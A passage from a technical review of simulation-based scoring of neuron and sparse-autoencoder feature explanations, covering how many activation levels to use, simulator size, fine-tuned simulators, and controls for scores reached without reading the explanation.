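| 10 described levels | 165 | 0.476 | 0.197 |
| 10 numerals with a legend | 110 | 0.463 | Not tested |

Two levels can work even though activations vary continuously, because Jev's prediction is an expected value. With levels 0 and 1, the expected value is the probability of "the described thing", which can be any number between 0 and 1. Using fewer levels therefore doesn't make the predictions coarser. These results don't carry over to written-out simulation, where fewer levels would make the predictions coarser because the simulator could only answer 0 or 1.

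On the SAE features, the scores fall as the number of levels rises, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. Ten levels scored lower than four on 32 of the 49 features. In a single comparison, a split at least that uneven would occur 4.4 percent of the time if neither version were better. But Chen compared five versions with the four-level one (two of them left the token out of the question), and more comparisons make it more likely that one looks significant by chance. Correcting for this raises the probability to 8.9 percent, above the usual threshold of 5 percent. The difference between two and four levels was even smaller.

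The bare numerals did worse than the four described levels even after the correction, scoring lower on 36 of the 49 features. One possible reason is that Jev made too little use of the legend. Chen cites other work in which a model of this type followed an option's name instead of its description. OpenAI's prompts also use bare numerals, without a legend, but their solved examples show how to use the numbers, so they may not have the same weakness.

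A scale that works best on these texts may also not work best on ordinary ones. The texts are the joined snippets described earlier, in which a token's position reveals much of the answer, and characters in 359 of the 392 passages were garbled when Chen joined the snippets.

The order reversed on the 400 neurons. Two levels scored 0.019 below ten on average and did worse on 258 neurons, far too many to be due to chance. Jev's answers vary slightly when it receives the same input twice, but this is unlikely to be the cause either, because predictions from repeated runs on the SAE features had a correlation of at least 0.995. The 0.019 difference is about half of Jev's lead over GPT-4 with ten levels, so the choice of levels alone can halve the measured gap between two simulators.

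Chen's experiments don't explain the reversal. A yes-or-no question may suit SAE features because they are inactive on most tokens and their explanations tend to be more specific, whereas a neuron's vague explanation may have "a weak connection" to more tokens. But the two tests also used different texts, subject models and sources of explanations, and any of these could be responsible.

The results therefore don't show which number of levels is best. They come from a single simulator, and the versions differ in wording and prompt length as well as in the number of levels, so a better-worded ten-level scale might have done best on both tests. Chen also didn't vary the levels for a model that generates text, such as GPT-4 or Llama.

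In practice, cost may decide how many levels to use, because Jev's prompts repeat the descriptions for every token. Chen estimates that scoring 100,000 features, with 100 texts of 32 tokens each, would cost \$931 with two levels and \$2,222 with ten. Using ten levels would bring no measurable improvement for SAE features on the texts Chen used, but would raise the average score for neurons by about 0.02.

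## Simulator size and capability

Using a different model as the simulator changes *M* in the formula, and OpenAI tried this in the original 2023 project. The credits of the paper by Bills and colleagues list experiments on the size of the simulator, explainer and subject model. According to Atkinson and Feucht's summary of the results, simulation improved with the size of the simulator but stayed below human performance, as measured by human evaluation. They also report that larger explainers helped, though slowly, while larger subject models made scores fall sharply.

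Human evaluation matters here because a higher average correlation doesn't show that a simulator interprets explanations more like a person would, which is OpenAI's ideal.

*用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"), a set of Chinese-language lecture slides on the paper, gives GPT-2 neurons an average score of 0.15 with GPT-4's explanations and 0.18 with explanations written by people. Replacing GPT-4 with a human explainer while keeping the same simulator therefore added 0.03, which is a useful comparison for the effect of changing the simulator.

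### Five simulators with the same explanations

The best-controlled later comparison extends Chen's test of Jev against GPT-4 on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, which Chen drew before looking at any scores. Chen gave the same explanations and texts to three more simulators: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two small open models from the Laya project. Like Jev, the Laya models choose among listed answers instead of writing text.

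| Simulator | Parameters | Mean score | Difference from GPT-4 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, ten levels | Undisclosed | 0.197 | +0.037 | Below 0.001 |
| GPT-4, published 2023 | Thought to be 1.75 trillion | 0.160 | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 0.125 | −0.035 | 0.08 |
| laya-multilingual | 322 million | 0.012 | −0.148 | Below 0.001 |
| laya-typed-decisions | 421 million | 0.000 | −0.160 | Below 0.001 |

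The p-values come from sign tests, which count the neurons on which each simulator scores higher and ignore the size of the difference. Each p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if neither simulator were better.

In OpenAI's data, human explanations scored 0.03 higher than GPT-4's. Switching the simulator from GPT-4 to Jev raised scores by slightly more than that, with the explanations unchanged. The two figures come from different samples of neurons, so the comparison is only approximate.

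Establishing this lead took a fairly large sample. In a pilot with 40 neurons, Jev was ahead by 0.025, but the p-value was 0.27. Chen then specified the main test in advance and extended the sample to 400 neurons. The result holds without the pilot neurons, with Jev ahead on 232 of the other 360. A typical paper that compares simulators on a few dozen neurons could easily miss a difference of this size.

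Jev's lead doesn't establish that it is the better simulator. The lead doesn't appear in rank correlation, and most of it comes from predicting which texts contain activity rather than which tokens within them are active. OpenAI's data have also been public since 2023, so Jev's undisclosed training data may include them. Chen presents Jev as proof that a scorer can make real use of explanations and doesn't recommend it over others.

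GPT-4 may have had its own advantage, because it was simulating from explanations it had written. Jev's higher score is some evidence against a strong effect of this kind, though Jev's other strengths could have hidden a weaker one.

Llama scored 0.035 lower than GPT-4 on average, a gap almost as large as Jev's lead over GPT-4, even though it scored higher than GPT-4 on 182 of the 400 neurons, or nearly half. Llama may have lost by larger margins than it won by, which a sign test can't detect. If the standard error of Llama's deficit was similar to the 0.006 for the difference between Jev and GPT-4, the deficit is probably real. Llama also did worse than GPT-4 in rank correlation, and it scored higher than Jev on only 102 neurons.

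The comparison between Llama and GPT-4 is the closest of these to a test of size, because Llama used OpenAI's all-at-once prompt. Llama reached 78 percent of GPT-4's mean score with about 220 times fewer parameters, if the estimate of GPT-4's size is right. But Llama 3.1 is also newer and was trained differently, so this result is weak evidence of what an 8-billion-parameter model from 2023 would have scored.

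The Laya models received the same input as Jev, so differences in the prompt can't explain their failure. On a subset of 100 neurons, neither Laya model did measurably better with the right explanation than with another neuron's. Chen also tried presenting the texts differently, which didn't help. Both models are small, but the main problem may be that they never trained on anything like this task. Size, training and read-out all vary together across the five simulators, so the table can't separate their effects.

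The size of the gap between two simulators also depends on the texts and on what they simulate. Chen compared Jev and Llama on two further sets of texts, both for 49 SAE features from GPT-2 small:

| Units and texts | Jev | Llama 8B | Llama as share of Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 neurons, top-and-random texts | 0.197 | 0.125 | 63% |
| 49 features, 64-token passages of web text | 0.331 | 0.194 | 59% |
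| 49 features, 17-token snippets from Neuronpedia | 0.478 | 0.386 | 81% |

Llama comes much closer to Jev on the snippets, which are short and so give a weak simulator less text in which to wrongly predict activity. Testing simulators only on such snippets could make a small model look nearly good enough, even though it would fall well behind on longer passages.

The comparison doesn't include a current large language model, though Chen had planned to run one. GPT-4's published predictions are more than three years old, and the stronger models released since then may well score higher on the same explanations.

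### Why a weaker simulator lowers the score

The simplest account is that a weaker simulator adds noise. Suppose a strong simulator predicts $s$ on a token and a weak one predicts $s+\varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with $s$ or with the true activation $a$. The errors don't change how the predictions vary together with the true activations, because they cancel out over many tokens. They do make the predictions vary more overall, and the correlation divides by that variation. The result is

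$$\operatorname{corr}(a,\,s+\varepsilon)=\operatorname{corr}(a,\,s)\times\frac{\operatorname{sd}(s)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(s)+\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)}}$$

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the noise has the same variance as the signal $s$, the fraction is 1 divided by the square root of 2, or 0.71. An explanation that scores 0.50 with the strong simulator then scores about 0.35 with the weak one.

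| Noise variance relative to signal variance | Factor | A score of 0.50 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The formula can also be used to calculate how much noise would account for a lower score. Llama's mean score was 0.78 times GPT-4's. If Llama's predictions were GPT-4's plus noise, and the factor were the same for every neuron, the noise would have about 64 percent of the variance of the signal. Under the same assumptions, the noise for laya-multilingual would have almost 180 times the variance of the signal, so its predictions would contain hardly any signal.

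"Noise" here means errors unrelated to the neuron, even if they are the same on every run. Jev gives nearly the same answers every time, so repeating the same prompt and averaging the answers would do little to reduce its noise. Averaging over different prompts, for example with different solved examples, could help if each prompt leads to different errors. With four prompts whose errors are independent, the noise variance falls to a quarter, and in the example above the score would rise from 0.35 to 0.45. This would also test the noise account, because a much smaller rise than the formula predicts would mean that the errors are mostly systematic.

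The formula fails when errors are systematic, as real errors often are. In the first worked example, simulator B's predictions differ from simulator A's by +2 on "Our", −3 on "neighbours", −3 on "gathered" and +4 on "together". Treating these differences as unrelated noise, the formula turns A's score of 0.99 into 0.79. B's actual score is lower, at 0.57, because B predicts too little on the two tokens where the neuron is active and too much on two where it isn't, so its errors are negatively correlated with the true activations.

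*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an SAE feature whose explanation mentions verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate direction, movement or progression. In a text containing "three months to close down" and "Everybody waited for Mr. Smith to speak", the simulator predicted activity on "waited" and on the "to" before "speak", but missed the real activity in "to close down". The explanation scored only 0.04. These errors are systematic, since a person who read the explanation literally could easily make them too. The explanation is too vague to identify which of these words activate the feature, so a better simulator might not do much better with it.

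A simulator's systematic errors can also raise a score. Suppose a neuron responds to all words for groups of people, but its explanation is only "words for family members". A simulator that applies the explanation correctly predicts 0 on "neighbours" and "teammates". One that applies it to any mention of people predicts some activity there and may score higher, despite interpreting the explanation less accurately. So a higher average score, including one from a larger simulator, is only partial evidence of better simulation.

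The limits of the scale cause a milder problem. Predictions must lie between 0 and 10, so an error can only be upwards when the correct prediction is 0 and downwards when it is 10. These errors partly compress the signal towards the middle of the scale. Linear rescaling doesn't change the score, so only the irregular part of the error acts as noise.

### Scorer size in simulation, detection and fuzzing

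*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* also compares three scorers on the same explanations. The features come from an SAE for Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, and the table gives median scores.

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

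Guessing scores about 0.5 in fuzzing and detection, while a useless explanation scores about 0 in simulation. Claude and Llama 70B do about equally well on the two yes-or-no tasks, fuzzing and detection, but Claude does better in simulation. The reason given is that simulation is more complex, which seems plausible because a fuzzing scorer only has to judge tokens that are already marked, while a simulator has to work out which tokens activate the neuron.

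One explanation, which describes a feature as activating on web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing but only 0.19 in simulation. Fuzzing was easy because the marked tokens were either parts of web addresses or something else entirely. In simulation, the model had to decide which parts of each address would activate the feature. The explanation lacks that detail, so a more capable simulator would help only if it could guess it.

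The drop for Llama 8B in fuzzing and detection may not be reliable. The medians and quartiles for these two tasks are the same as those in another table, where Llama 8B is the explainer instead of the scorer. This could be a coincidence or a copying error. The quartiles for simulation differ between the two tables, so that result looks independent.

Claude's lead of 0.04 in simulation could be partly due to a difference in read-outs if the Llama models used all-at-once simulation, which isn't possible with Claude. The simulation scores also cover only about 100 features.

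The table for explainers allows a direct comparison between changing the explainer and changing the simulator. Llama 70B appears to have been the simulator when the explainer varied and the explainer when the simulator varied.

| Model that changes | Score when it is the explainer | Score when it is the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Llama 70B | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Llama 8B | 0.26 | 0.26 |

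Replacing Claude with Llama 8B lowers the score by 0.04 when the model writes the explanations and by 0.07 when it simulates. The score is supposed to measure explanations, but over this range of models it depends at least as much on the simulator. A median of 0.26, as in the last row, can mean that a small model wrote the explanations and a larger one simulated them, or the reverse, so the median alone doesn't show which setup was used.

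Human explanations reached 0.36 in the same test, the highest score. So the choice of explainer can affect the score more than the choice among these three simulators, if the explainers differ enough.

Simulation scores may also agree better with other scores when the simulator is stronger. On about 100 features, the rank correlation between simulation and fuzzing scores was 0.69 with Llama 70B as the simulator and 0.75 with Claude. The correlation with detection scores rose from 0.31 to 0.38. These increases fit the noise account, since random errors in one score weaken its correlation with any other. With so few features, though, the increases could partly be chance.

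Simulator size also affects how much simulation costs relative to fuzzing. If Llama 70B does both, simulation costs an estimated 28 times as much. If Llama 70B is good enough for fuzzing but simulation needs Claude, the ratio rises to more than 300, based on the earlier estimates for the read-out that works with Claude.

### Simulators used in published work

Researchers have mostly used whichever simulator was available and affordable at the time. The table lists some published scores along with who or what wrote the explanations. The scores are means, except those from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which are medians.

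| Source | Explainer | Simulator | Units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.15 |
| Bills and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.18 |
| Chen | GPT-4 | Jev | GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.197 |
| Chen | GPT-4 | Llama 8B | GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.125 |
| Chen | From Neuronpedia | Jev | GPT-2 small features, web text | 0.331 |
| Chen | From Neuronpedia | Llama 8B | GPT-2 small features, web text | 0.194 |
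| *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* | Llama 70B | Llama 70B | Gemma 2 9B features | 0.29 |
| *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemma 2 9B features | 0.33 |
| *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* | People | Llama 70B | Gemma 2 9B features | 0.36 |

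Other published scores come from GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Gemini Flash.

Comparing explanation scores from different simulators can lead to wrong conclusions. OpenAI found that human explanations scored higher than GPT-4's when both were scored with the same simulator. But human explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons scored 0.18, and GPT-4's explanations scored 0.197 with Jev, so comparing these two numbers would wrongly suggest that GPT-4 explains neurons better than people do.

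Comparisons between neurons and features have the same problem. Features may well be easier to explain, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* supports this with fuzzing and detection scores from a single scorer. But the difference between simulation scores of 0.15 for GPT-2 XL neurons and 0.29 for Gemma features is not strong evidence for it, because the simulator, the explainer, the subject model and the texts also differ. The choice of average also matters. GPT-4's scores on Chen's 400 neurons have a mean of 0.160 and a median of only 0.099, because a minority of neurons score much higher than the rest.

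Progress over time is especially hard to judge. OpenAI expected explanations to improve as models became more capable, and Bills and colleagues found that scores rise with a more capable explainer. But a research group that replaces its explainer usually has a new simulator available too, and if it upgrades both at once, scores can rise even if the explanations haven't improved. In Chen's comparison, the same GPT-4 explanations from 2023 scored higher with Jev as the simulator. To avoid this problem, a group can rescore its old explanations with the new simulator or keep one open-weight simulator fixed from year to year. The second option takes less compute, but a fixed simulator may eventually be too weak to follow more detailed explanations.

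## Simulators fine-tuned for the task

A prompted language model learns the simulation task from instructions and a few solved examples. A researcher can also fine-tune a model by training it further on many solved examples, so that it can do the task without any in the prompt. A small fine-tuned model can score higher than a much larger prompted one. Fine-tuning also changes what the score measures, because the simulator learns how to interpret explanations from examples of neurons' activations.

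The main example is *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, by Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a non-profit lab. They set out to describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each neuron needed two descriptions because these neurons can have strongly negative activations as well as positive ones. With 25 candidates for each description, the simulator had to score about 23 million candidates. Prompted simulation was too slow for this, partly because only a large model does the task well from a prompt and partly because the prompts are long.

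### How the training works

Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model whose neurons they wanted to describe. The input is a description followed by a text, with no instructions, solved examples or "unknown" placeholders. At every position, the fine-tuned model predicts the activation level of the current token, from 0 to 10, instead of the next token. If the description is "phrases related to community" and the neuron's highest activation is 4, the earlier example gives these targets:

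| Token | Our | neighbours | gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Target level | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The training loss ignores the positions of the description. With the standard loss for language models, the loss on a text of $T$ tokens is

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(\ell_t\mid h,\,d_1,\dots,d_t)$$

where $h$ is the description, $d_1,\dots,d_t$ are the tokens so far and $\ell_t$ is the correct level. If the model gives level 10 a probability of 0.5 on "neighbours", that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11.

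This loss doesn't depend on the order of the levels, so a wrong guess of 9 raises it as much as a wrong guess of 0. But its average is lowest when the model's probabilities are accurate, and the expected value of accurate probabilities is close to the best possible prediction for a correlation score. Fine-tuning therefore trains the simulator almost directly for a high score.

The training also needs descriptions, and accurate ones take a lot of work to write by hand. Choi and colleagues used descriptions written by GPT-4o-mini. They first paired each text for 2,109 neurons with a random candidate description, which gave about 105,000 training examples. They used the resulting simulator to score the candidates for 2,000 new neurons, then trained a second simulator on about 20,000 examples that used only the highest-scoring candidates.

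The second stage matters because many random candidates are poor. When a description is wrong, the loss still rewards the correct activations, so the simulator learns to compensate for the description's errors. For example, GPT-4o-mini might often write "technical terms" for neurons that respond to punctuation in code. A simulator could then improve its predictions by learning to predict activity on brackets whenever a description mentions technical terms, whereas a person reading the same description would look for technical terms. Better training descriptions reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the simulator is still trained to match the neuron's activations rather than a person's reading of the description.

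### Why the simulator and subject model share a tokenizer

The fine-tuned simulator makes one prediction for each token of its own input, but scoring requires one for each token of the subject model's text. If the subject model treats "neighbours" as one token and the simulator splits it into "neigh" and "bours", then "Our neighbours gathered" has three true activations but four predictions, which can't be paired one to one. Choi and colleagues avoid this by using the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, for both models. A later simulator from Transluce also loads the tokenizer of the Llama model it scores, and it runs only with the lab's own code.

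OpenAI's prompts can work when the simulator and the model being explained use different tokenizers, because each token has its own line or its own prompt, and the code checks whether the simulator has split a token. Sharing a tokenizer still has an advantage, because some Llama tokens are only part of a character and turn into nonsense when written out in a prompt. The fine-tuned simulator avoids this problem because it receives the tokens themselves.

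The shared tokenizer initially kept the simulator from scoring some descriptions. Llama uses special tokens as control markers, for example to open a text or end a turn in a conversation, and some neurons respond to them. A description of such a neuron has to name the marker, but the tokenizer converts the name into the marker itself. Choi and colleagues added four stand-in tokens to the simulator's vocabulary to replace the markers, and made sure the training data included 109 neurons whose descriptions mention a marker.

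This design makes it harder to compare subject models. A simulator with Llama's tokenizer can't directly score neurons from GPT-2 or Gemma, so each model family needs either its own simulator or some way of matching tokens. Using separate simulators makes scores hard to compare between families.

### Comparison with a prompted simulator

Choi and colleagues tested the simulator on 100 neurons, each with one description from their automated explainer and one from a human expert. They rescored the descriptions with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using OpenAI's all-at-once method.

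| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions | Neurons where automated scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 |
| Prompted Llama 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 |

Changing the simulator moved the averages by more than 0.2, about four times as much as changing from human to automated descriptions, which moved them by 0.06 at most.

This also helps explain why the scores are so much higher than OpenAI's. GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons averaged 0.15, compared with 0.61 for the Llama descriptions, but half of that difference disappears when a prompted model scores the Llama descriptions. The rest could come from better explanations, the different subject model or the scoring texts, which contained 20 top texts for every 5 random ones.

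Both of the prompted model's average scores are about 62 percent of the fine-tuned model's. The noise formula from the last section gives about the same ratio for both averages if the prompted model's predictions are the fine-tuned model's plus random errors with 1.6 times the variance of the signal. But the averages would look much the same if the fine-tuned model had learned associations that raise all scores and no human reader would share. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the prompted model, because Choi and colleagues didn't try to improve its prompt and the fine-tuned model had trained on similar texts and descriptions.

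The cost saving is much clearer. Simulation for all the neurons took 2,891 GPU-hours and cost \$5,174, or about half a second of GPU time and 0.02 cents per candidate description. The same number of scores would have cost almost \$7 million at the 30 cents per score that Neuronpedia gave for GPT-4. Based on the earlier estimate for all-at-once simulation with Llama 70B, they would have cost about \$206,000 with 25 texts per description, and those texts were shorter.

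There is much less evidence on whether the simulator agrees with people. With either simulator, neurons whose human-written descriptions scored well also tended to have automated descriptions that scored well. Choi and colleagues call this a good sign but no guarantee. Some neurons may simply be easier to describe than others, which would produce the same pattern even if the simulator interpreted words differently from people.

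The human descriptions were also partly fitted to the simulator, so they aren't an independent check. Four experts wrote descriptions for a few neurons, and the rest were written by the one who scored consistently higher, who was also one of the researchers. This person could see the simulator's scores and revise, and tried about three descriptions per neuron. A direct test would be to have people predict activations from a description and compare their predictions with the simulator's. Choi and colleagues suggest collecting such human predictions as training data in future work.

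### Using the score to choose explanations

A cheap simulator makes it practical to write many descriptions and keep the best. For one neuron in the last layer, five candidates received very different scores:

| Candidate description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Particular capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
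| Delimited terms, especially technical ones | 0.04 |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

The neuron and the texts are the same in every row, so a simulator that ignored the description would give all five descriptions the same score. At least for this neuron, the simulator clearly uses the description, and the highest-scoring description is precise enough for a person to check.

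Choi and colleagues then trained an explainer on the explanations that the simulator scored highest. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons, with separate candidates for positive and negative activations, and they trained a copy of the model to produce the highest-scoring one. With 50 attempts, the trained copy scored as well as the original would with about 150. They used the copy to write 25 candidates for every neuron in the database and again kept the one the simulator scored highest. They then trained a second explainer, based on Llama 8B, on the selected explanations for 8,000 neurons, and it scored slightly higher than the first.

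The score also guided the design of the explainer's prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and adding more solved examples each lowered the score. *NeuronScope* also scores candidate explanations by simulation on held-out texts, so more than one lab uses this kind of selection.

### Explanations fitted to one simulator

Repeated selection can favour descriptions that suit a particular simulator. Suppose a candidate's score is $q+b$, where $q$ is the score it would get from an ideal human-like reader and $b$ is a bonus or penalty from the simulator's habits. If the two vary independently between candidates and follow normal distributions, choosing the best of $k$ candidates raises the expected score by

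$$c_k\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2}$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of $q$ and $b$, and $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal values, about 1.97 for 25 candidates. The share of the gain that comes from the simulator's habits is $\sigma_b^2/(\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2)$.

With invented values of 0.10 for $\sigma_q$ and 0.05 for $\sigma_b$, selection adds 0.22 to the score, of which 0.18 is real improvement and 0.04 comes from habits. Selection is still worthwhile here, but the reported gain is too large. An explainer that trains on the winners can learn both parts and start the next round of selection from there.

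Choi and colleagues found that the selected descriptions scored only 0.04 lower on new texts, so selection hadn't fitted them much to the particular texts used. But the same simulator scored the new texts, so any increase in scores from its habits would carry over, and this test wouldn't reveal it. Scoring the descriptions with a second simulator that has different habits would remove that increase.

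The automated descriptions also outscored the human ones when the simulator was a prompted Llama 70B, which suggests that their lead did not come only from exploiting the fine-tuned simulator. The lead shrank from 0.06 to 0.04 but remained about 11 or 12 percent of the human score, although rounding makes these percentages rough. The result was also less certain, with a p-value of 0.02 compared with 4 in a billion for the fine-tuned simulator. In a separate test of the explainer's prompt, highlighting active tokens scored higher than listing tokens with their activations under both simulators.

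These results are evidence that selection doesn't mostly exploit one simulator's quirks. They are weaker evidence about biases the two simulators share, because both belong to the Llama 3.1 family. Neither test compares the selected candidates with randomly chosen ones under the second simulator, which would show directly how much of the gain from selection remains.

Another reason to use a simulator from a different family is that the fine-tuned simulator began as a copy of the subject model. It probably still computes something close to the true activations as it reads the text. When the description is vague, it might learn to use these internal signals, which no human reader has. This is only a possibility, but later work on explainers makes it more plausible.

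### A simulator for explainers that read activations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainers that receive a feature's direction instead of example texts. They insert the direction into the explainer's input as if it were a word, and the explainer learns to describe what activates the feature. They found that a model generally explains its own features better than a different model does, even when the other model is more capable.

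Their simulator follows the method of Choi and colleagues, but its training descriptions are Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. They formally define the explainer's training target as the explanation with the highest simulation score, but their experiments used Neuronpedia's labels instead, so the simulator was mainly used to evaluate the results. Their formula averages the correlation over separate texts, whereas OpenAI's code pools all tokens, so the scores aren't directly comparable with most of those above.

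A second measure used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge of how similar each explanation was to the Neuronpedia label.

| Source of the explanation | Similarity to the label | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 0.762 | 0.451 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained | 0.771 | 0.427 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.585 | 0.337 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of 5 | 0.401 | 0.364 |
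| Neuronpedia label | 1.000 | 0.433 |

The trained Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than the labels it had learned to imitate. Li and colleagues attribute this to errors in the labels. When they examined 100 explanations that the judge had given the lowest rating, they blamed poor labels for more than 40 percent of them. One label described a feature as responding to "technical terms and phrases", but the feature responds to contrasts such as "rather than", which the trained explainer had correctly identified.

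The simulator may also have inflated the explainer's scores. Both models were trained on Neuronpedia labels, so the explainer may have learned to write in the typical style of a label, which the simulator had learned to interpret. The judge's ratings can't show whether this happened, because the judge treats the label as the correct answer and can never rate another explanation above it. Rescoring the explanations and labels with a prompted simulator from a different model family would help test for this.

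The two measures also rank some explanations differently. The untrained model scores far below the most similar training label with the judge but above it in simulation. This doesn't show that either measure is wrong, since the judge measures similarity to a label and the simulator measures predicted activity. But using only one of them could change which method looks better. Li and colleagues could use only a simulator trained on SAE features for whole activation vectors, because those vectors have no labels.

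Natural language autoencoders, introduced in the Transformer Circuits Thread, use one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. A good reconstruction shows that the second model can use the description, but people may interpret it differently.

### An encoder that does well without explanations

Chen trained a much smaller simulator and tested whether it needed the explanations. The simulator was a 22.7-million-parameter encoder, a network that reads a whole text at once and doesn't generate any. It received an explanation and a snippet and learned to predict which GPT-2 tokens would activate an SAE feature. A shared tokenizer is convenient but not essential. The encoder's tokenizer differed from GPT-2's, so Chen matched each GPT-2 token to the first overlapping piece in the encoder's input.

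Chen trained the encoder on Neuronpedia's stored snippets for 360 features, used another 40 features to decide when to stop training, and tested the encoder on 100 more. Most of the training snippets have their strongest activation on the middle token, so a simulator can learn where activity usually occurs without learning what the explanation means.

| Test | Score | Share of full score |
|---|---|---|
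| Correct explanation, held-out features | 0.526 | 100% |
| Separate encoder trained without explanations | 0.438 | 83% |
| Another feature's explanation | About 0.16 | 31% |
| Blank explanation | About 0.06 | 12% |
| Correct explanation, naturally cut text | 0.193 | 37% |

The encoder trained without explanations scored almost as well as the full encoder, but the full encoder lost more than two thirds of its score when it received the wrong explanation (second and third rows). These results are compatible because a wrong explanation can direct the full encoder's predictions to the wrong words, while the encoder trained without explanations relies entirely on the snippets. Its score shows how much a simulator can learn from snippets alone, and explanations added only 0.088 to that score.

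The full encoder may have scored low with a blank explanation because it had never received one in training, so the low score doesn't show that it relied on explanations for 88 percent of its score. Chen had decided in advance to conclude that the encoder used a shortcut only if it kept at least half its score with a blank explanation and lost at least half on natural text. It didn't meet the first condition, so the planned test didn't establish a shortcut. The encoder trained without explanations provides stronger evidence of one.

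The drop on natural text is also hard to interpret. The encoder's score fell 63 percent, to 0.193, but the score of the prompted Llama 8B, which had never trained on the snippets, also halved, to 0.194. Natural texts are longer and the mix of active and inactive texts differs, so some of the encoder's drop probably isn't due to its training. The encoder still scored about the same as Llama, a model about 350 times larger, but without a control on natural text, it's unclear how much of the encoder's score depends on the explanation.

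### Controls for larger simulators

Transluce's 2024 simulator differs from the encoder in ways that could make it rely more on descriptions. It is about 350 times larger, and its first training stage alone used more than ten times as many texts. Its web texts were random 65-token stretches, so the strongest activation should have no fixed position. The five candidates' scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.86, which shows that the simulator can distinguish a good description from a bad one.

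The simulator could still have learned other regularities. Most of its training texts were among a neuron's most activating ones, so it could have learned to predict some activity in almost every text. Every text also began with the same 30-token chat prefix, where a given neuron's activations are always the same because they don't depend on later text. If the score includes those tokens, the simulator could score higher by learning neurons' typical activations on them. Neither regularity would explain why one description scores higher than another for the same neuron, but both could raise the average score.

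The most informative control would be to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same texts without descriptions. If it scored 0.5, most of the 0.61 score would be achievable without descriptions. If it scored close to zero, we could infer little about larger simulators from the encoder's result. Giving the existing simulator another neuron's description would instead test whether its predictions depend on having the right one. Both tests should also use naturally cut text and neurons that were not used in training.

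Running the test with another neuron's description on 2,000 neurons would take about half an hour on one GPU, at half a second for each of the two descriptions per neuron.

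## Scores reached without reading the explanation

Chen's small encoder kept most of its score when trained without explanations, so a high simulation score doesn't prove that a simulator used the explanation. To test whether it did, Chen compares the score with two controls on the same neurons and texts. One changes the explanation, and the other replaces the simulator with a simple rule.

### Two controls

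A shuffled-explanation control gives the simulator another neuron's explanation and leaves everything else the same. The score should fall to about zero if the simulator uses the explanation, and it won't change if the simulator doesn't use it. A drop to about zero would show that the simulator doesn't score well just by predicting activity on words that tend to activate neurons in general.

A wrong explanation can mislead a simulator, so giving it one is different from giving it no explanation. For example, a simulator given "words about cooking" for the community neuron from the earlier example might predict 6 on "Mix" and 0 on the other five tokens, which would score −0.29. A simulator that had learned to do well without any explanation could also be misled this way, so a low score with a wrong explanation doesn't prove that the simulator needed the right one.

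An explanation-free rule predicts a neuron's activations using only features that result from how researchers assembled the scoring data, such as a token's position or the text it belongs to, without using the explanation or the words. One such rule predicts 1 on the ninth token of every text and 0 on all others. If this rule scores 0.5, a simulator's score of 0.5 on the same texts is no evidence that the explanation is good.

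Chen counts a score as evidence about the explanation only if it is higher than the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and if using a shuffled explanation lowers it to that rule's level or below. Ideally, researchers choose the rules in advance, because the best of many rules can score well by luck.

A predictor that uses the words but not the explanation does not meet this definition. OpenAI compared its explanations with such a predictor, which Atkinson and Feucht describe as a lookup table of the neuron's average activation on each token. Building the table requires the neuron's true activations, so it mainly shows how well someone could predict the neuron's activations without context.

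### Peaks on the middle token

Neuronpedia's stored snippets for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long, and its software cuts them around the feature's strongest activation. Chen checked 500 randomly chosen features and found the peak on the middle token in 91.3 percent of the snippets that contain activity. A rule that predicts 1 on the middle token and 0 on the other sixteen scores 0.732 on average.

A formula shows where such a high score comes from. If a feature is active only on middle tokens, the rule scores

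$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

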